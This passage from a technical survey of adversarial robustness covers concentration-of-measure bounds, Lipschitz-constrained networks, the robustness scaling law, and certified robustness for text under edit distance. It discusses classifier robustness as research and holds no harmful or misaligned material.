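Prach and Lampert also proved that an amount of data exponential in the input dimension is always enough. If inputs have d coordinates between 0 and 1, and some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size r, then a nearest-neighbour rule can reach 99 percent robust accuracy at size r/2 with 37⌈1/r⌉^d training examples. For r = 0.106 and the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples. This is far too many for the theorem to be a useful guarantee in practice, although real images have far more structure than a random table.

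### The argument from concentration of measure

Several theorems suggest that small harmful perturbations exist for any classifier that makes some errors. They rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions in which almost every point lies close to any set of moderate probability.

Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and let p be its probability. In this argument, an attack succeeds if it moves an input into E, where the classifier is wrong about the perturbed input itself. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε therefore succeeds on every input within ε of E. Now suppose that the inputs follow a single Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues applied to noisy copies of an image, no set of probability p gains less from being enlarged by ε than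 a half-space does. A half-space of probability p begins at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(p) from the mean, and enlarging it moves its edge ε closer. Hence

$$\Pr[\text{error under attack}]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

If a classifier has a clean error of 1 percent, its error under attack reaches 50 percent by ε = 2.33σ and 99 percent by ε = 4.65σ. These perturbations are small compared with the distance of a typical input from the mean, which is about 55σ for an input with 3,072 coordinates. The lower bound on the error under attack is zero for a classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs.

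Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any concentrated distribution. Suppose that enlarging any set of probability at least one half by a distance a covers more than 1 − p of the inputs. Then at least half of the inputs lie within a of E. Otherwise, the inputs farther than a from E would have a probability of at least one half, and enlarging that set by a would reach E, which is impossible. Enlarging E by 2a therefore covers more than 1 − p of the inputs. If the input consists of d independent coordinates and the attacker can replace whole coordinates, changing a number of them proportional to √d is enough.

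The pixels of an image are not independent, so these results don't apply to images directly. Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi addressed this in 2018 by assuming that a smooth generator produces the images from Gaussian random numbers. If the generator has Lipschitz constant G and its random numbers have standard deviation 1, a change of 2.33 in those numbers changes the image by at most 2.33G. A small G therefore makes every classifier of these images more vulnerable.

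Ali Shafahi and colleagues allowed the distribution to have other shapes. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, quote their result for two classes on a sphere of radius 1. For any classifier, the share of one class that is open to an attack of size ε is at least

$$1-\alpha\beta\,e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where α is the highest density of that class and β depends only on the dimension. For d = 784 and ε = 0.2, the exponential is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The bound therefore leaves room for a robust classifier only if αβ is in the millions, which means that the class must be tightly packed somewhere on the sphere.

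### Do real images behave this way?

Pal and colleagues proved that tight packing is necessary for robustness. Scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1, and let A be the region that a classifier assigns to one class. An input is safe from attacks of size ε only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies in A. Let S be the set of safe points. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which compares the volume of a set with the volume of its enlargement,

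$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon)^d\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

If the classifier's error under attack is at most p, at least one class must have a fraction of at least 1 − p of its inputs in the safe part of its region. A 784-pixel image has a length of at most 28, and dividing by 28 scales a radius of 1.58 on MNIST to 0.056. The safe part then has about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of the region's volume. Real digits could well occupy such a small share, since almost every random 784-pixel image looks like static.

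Pal and colleagues also require that few inputs of one class lie within 2ε of the sets where the other classes are packed, because packing alone would allow all the classes to occupy the same place. With this added condition, a robust classifier exists, even on the sphere that Shafahi and colleagues studied. Like the theorem of Yang and colleagues, this result gives no general method for finding the classifier.

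Experiments can partly determine how concentrated real images are. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for sets of images with a given probability whose probability grows as little as possible when the sets are enlarged to include nearby images. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside them as the error region. For ℓ2 attacks, they built the error region from balls. The table compares the best regions they found with published classifiers trained to resist attacks.

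| Dataset and attack size | Error region found, before → after enlargement | Trained classifier, clean error → error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration alone makes an error of at most about 29 percent unavoidable, up to sampling error, because a better search could only find regions that grow less. Concentration therefore can't fully explain the trained classifier's 53 percent error. On MNIST with ℓ∞ attacks, the trained classifier's error is close to the estimate of the unavoidable error.

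Zhang and Evans (2021) point out in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that these error regions may be ones that no sensible classifier would have. For two Gaussian classes, the region that grows least lies far behind one centre, where the label is obvious, but real classifiers make most of their errors near the boundary. In the earlier example, the centres are 6 apart and σ = 1.5. If the midline determines the true label, an error region of probability 1 percent far behind one centre grows to about 4 percent under an attack of size 1, while a strip of the same probability along the midline grows to about 10 percent.

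Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to images whose labels people disagree about. They scored each image by subtracting the share of people who chose the official label from 1 and adding the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70 percent of people see a cat and 25 percent a dog, an image labelled "cat" scores 0.55. Most of the CIFAR-10 images that networks misclassified had high scores. When Zhang and Evans required the error region to have a similar average score, the upper limit on robustness was much lower than the one from concentration alone. This limit applies only to classifiers that make the same kind of errors as existing ones, but it suggests that ambiguous images explain more of the vulnerability than high-dimensional geometry does.

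### How large a smooth network has to be

Even if a robust classifier exists, a small network may be unable to represent it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters that fits n training examples closely has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here the inputs have length of about 1 and the model has a single output that tries to match labels between −1 and 1. With one parameter per training image, L is on the order of √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters, which is 150 million.

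The proof starts with a single function and random labels of −1 and +1. If the inputs come from a concentrated distribution, a function with a small L stays close to its average almost everywhere. That average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so the function outputs that label with a probability of only about e^{−d/L²}. Roughly half of the n training examples have that label, so the chance of fitting all n is about e^{−nd/L²}. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^{p − nd/L²}. This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L².

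The bound can't be improved much under these assumptions. A model that stores every training example and places a smooth bump of the right height around each needs n(d + 1) parameters and has a constant L.

The theorem has four main conditions. The inputs must come from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of such distributions. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit them with less error than the true pattern does. Finally, the weights must not be extremely large. Stopping training before the model fits the noise avoids the conclusion, as Bubeck and Sellke note, but compressing a large network into a small one does not.

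The dependence on concentration matters most for images. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a lower limit on L proportional to n^{1/d} for any distribution within a bounded region. For CIFAR-10, n^{1/d} is 1.004, so this limit barely constrains the network. The same paper reports that later work extended the original result from squared error to common classification losses.

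Bubeck and Sellke also give a rough estimate of the minimum number of parameters for real images, which they call highly speculative. Because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, Bubeck and Sellke replace d with a smaller effective dimension. For MNIST this gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment, accuracy under attack rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and continued to improve up to 3 million. For ImageNet the estimate is 10 to 100 billion, at least five times the size of the largest LipNeXt. The formula gives only a minimum, so a network of this size would not necessarily be robust.

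### Does a small Lipschitz constant cost accuracy?

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue that 1-Lipschitz networks are no less expressive than ordinary ones for classification, although researchers often describe them as less expressive. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any decision or certified radius. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, a task that requires an extremely intricate decision boundary.

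The loss of accuracy comes from requiring large margins. For two classes, a signed distance classifier with the most accurate boundary possible already certifies every input's exact distance to that boundary. Certifying a larger radius for some inputs requires moving the boundary, which can introduce errors.

Béthune and colleagues show that the loss determines how a network trades accuracy against robustness. If the cross-entropy loss multiplies the scores by a large constant, training favours accuracy. As the multiplier approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius of a misclassified input as negative. A few large radii can then outweigh many errors, and for some non-overlapping classes the resulting classifier is barely better than guessing. In Prach and Lampert's experiments on CIFAR-10, one 1-Lipschitz architecture reached either 93.2 percent clean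 accuracy or 61.7 percent certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, depending on the loss.

Bahmani proved a limit that applies to any loss function. If an input lies within ε of the classifier's decision boundary, either the classifier already mislabels it or an attack can make the classifier mislabel it. The clean error rate and the error rate under attack therefore add up to at least the share of inputs within ε of the boundary. If every accurate classifier has 10 percent of inputs that close to its boundary, no accurate classifier can have both error rates below 5 percent. Whether this limit forces a classifier to give up accuracy depends on the data. For example, it doesn't for the two Gaussian classes discussed earlier while ε is below Δ/2.

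### How much data and computing robustness takes

If a small L does not prevent a network from fitting the training data, the remaining problem is performance on new images. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network without convolutions that had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at radius 1, but much lower certified robust accuracy on the test images at every radius.

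They then trained on subsets of the dataset, adjusting the number of passes so that each run used the same computing. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. Extra computing without extra data helped much less. If the trend continued, raising this accuracy from 61.7 to 90 percent would take about 50 times as many images, or 2.5 million. It would probably take more, because the gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent, as they already do on MNIST.

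CIFAR-10 also has a weaker form of the tiny but informative coordinate in Prach and Lampert's theorem. Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and trained networks on images restricted to some of these directions.

| Directions kept, out of 3,072 | Share of the variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
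| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

An ordinary network can classify most photographs using variations so faint that a small perturbation could erase them. A robust network has to rely on larger variations, which make it harder to learn a rule that works on new images. When Prach and Lampert combined the first 16 directions with all those after the first 512, an ordinary network classified 86 percent of test images correctly, but a robust one reached only 35 percent robust accuracy.

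For robustness without certificates, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated the cost of further progress. They trained networks on attacked images, varying the size of the network and the number and quality of generated training images. They fitted the results with the formula

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{M^{b}}+E,$$

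where N is the number of parameters and M the number of training images. The other quantities are constants for a given image quality. However large N and M become, the loss stays above E.

Their best network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It kept 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack perturbations of ℓ∞ size 8/255, which Brau and colleagues still listed as the record in 2026. According to the fitted formula, accuracy levels off near 90 percent, and matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is a billion times what the best network used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain and assumes the training methods of 2024, but it makes a strong case that better methods are needed.

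These figures cannot be compared directly with certified ones, because the ℓ2 length of such an attack can be about 12 times the radius of 36/255 at which Prach and Lampert certified their networks.

### What a norm leaves out

Part of the gap to perfect accuracy arises because the attack limit allows perturbations large enough to change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that fooled their best network and estimated that about 10 percent of all attacked test images no longer fitted their original label. In one case, most viewers no longer saw a horse in an altered photograph of one. The study was small, but its estimate agrees with the plateau near 90 percent in the fitted formula. A classifier that changes its label to match what such an image now shows is counted as fooled, and a certificate covering perturbations of that size would guarantee the original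 label, which is now wrong.

A harmless change to an image can be larger than one that changes its class. If a handwritten digit contains a vertical white stroke 20 pixels high, moving the stroke one pixel sideways turns 20 pixels white and 20 black, a perturbation of ℓ2 size √40, or about 6.3. Adding ten white pixels across the top of an open "4" can turn it into a "9", with a perturbation of only about 3.2. No single ℓ2 radius can therefore include the shifted stroke and exclude the altered "4".

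One response is to certify a region with a different shape. Pal and colleagues built a classifier for data that lie near several low-dimensional flat surfaces, and it certifies polyhedra whose faces depend on the training data. On MNIST, these polyhedra include some perturbations that are too large for randomized smoothing to certify, but smoothing certifies others that the polyhedra don't include.

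Text needs a different measure of distance, because adding a letter changes the length of the input. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives the first Lipschitz certificates for this distance.

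Inside a network, a text becomes a sequence of vectors, so edit distance no longer applies. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance, which lines up two sequences as cheaply as possible. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. They then bound how much each layer can stretch this distance. The layer that turns characters into vectors has a constant M_E, the larger of the longest character vector and the greatest distance between two of them. A convolutional layer has a constant M_i, the sum of the norms of the weight matrices it applies at neighbouring positions. The last layer adds up the vectors and computes the scores with weights w_k. Multiplying these gives the most that one edit can change the lead of class y over class j:

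$$G_j=\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert\; M_1M_2\cdots M_m\; M_E .$$

The certified radius is the lead divided by G_j, rounded down to a whole number of edits, for the rival that gives the smallest result. A lead of 2.7 with G_j = 1.2 gives a certified radius of two edits.

On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the method certified 38.8 percent of test articles as correct and stable under one edit and 13.9 percent under two. It runs the network once per text, whereas an earlier method that covered only replacements needed a run for every possible replacement, which can mean tens of thousands. The new certificates apply to convolutional classifiers. Extending them to the transformers used in current language models would require replacing standard attention, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

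Edit distance is also an unreliable measure of similarity in meaning. Replacing one letter turns "this film is not worth seeing" into "this film is now worth seeing". If a film-review classifier has a certified radius of one edit at the first sentence, it gives both sentences the same label, so one label is wrong.
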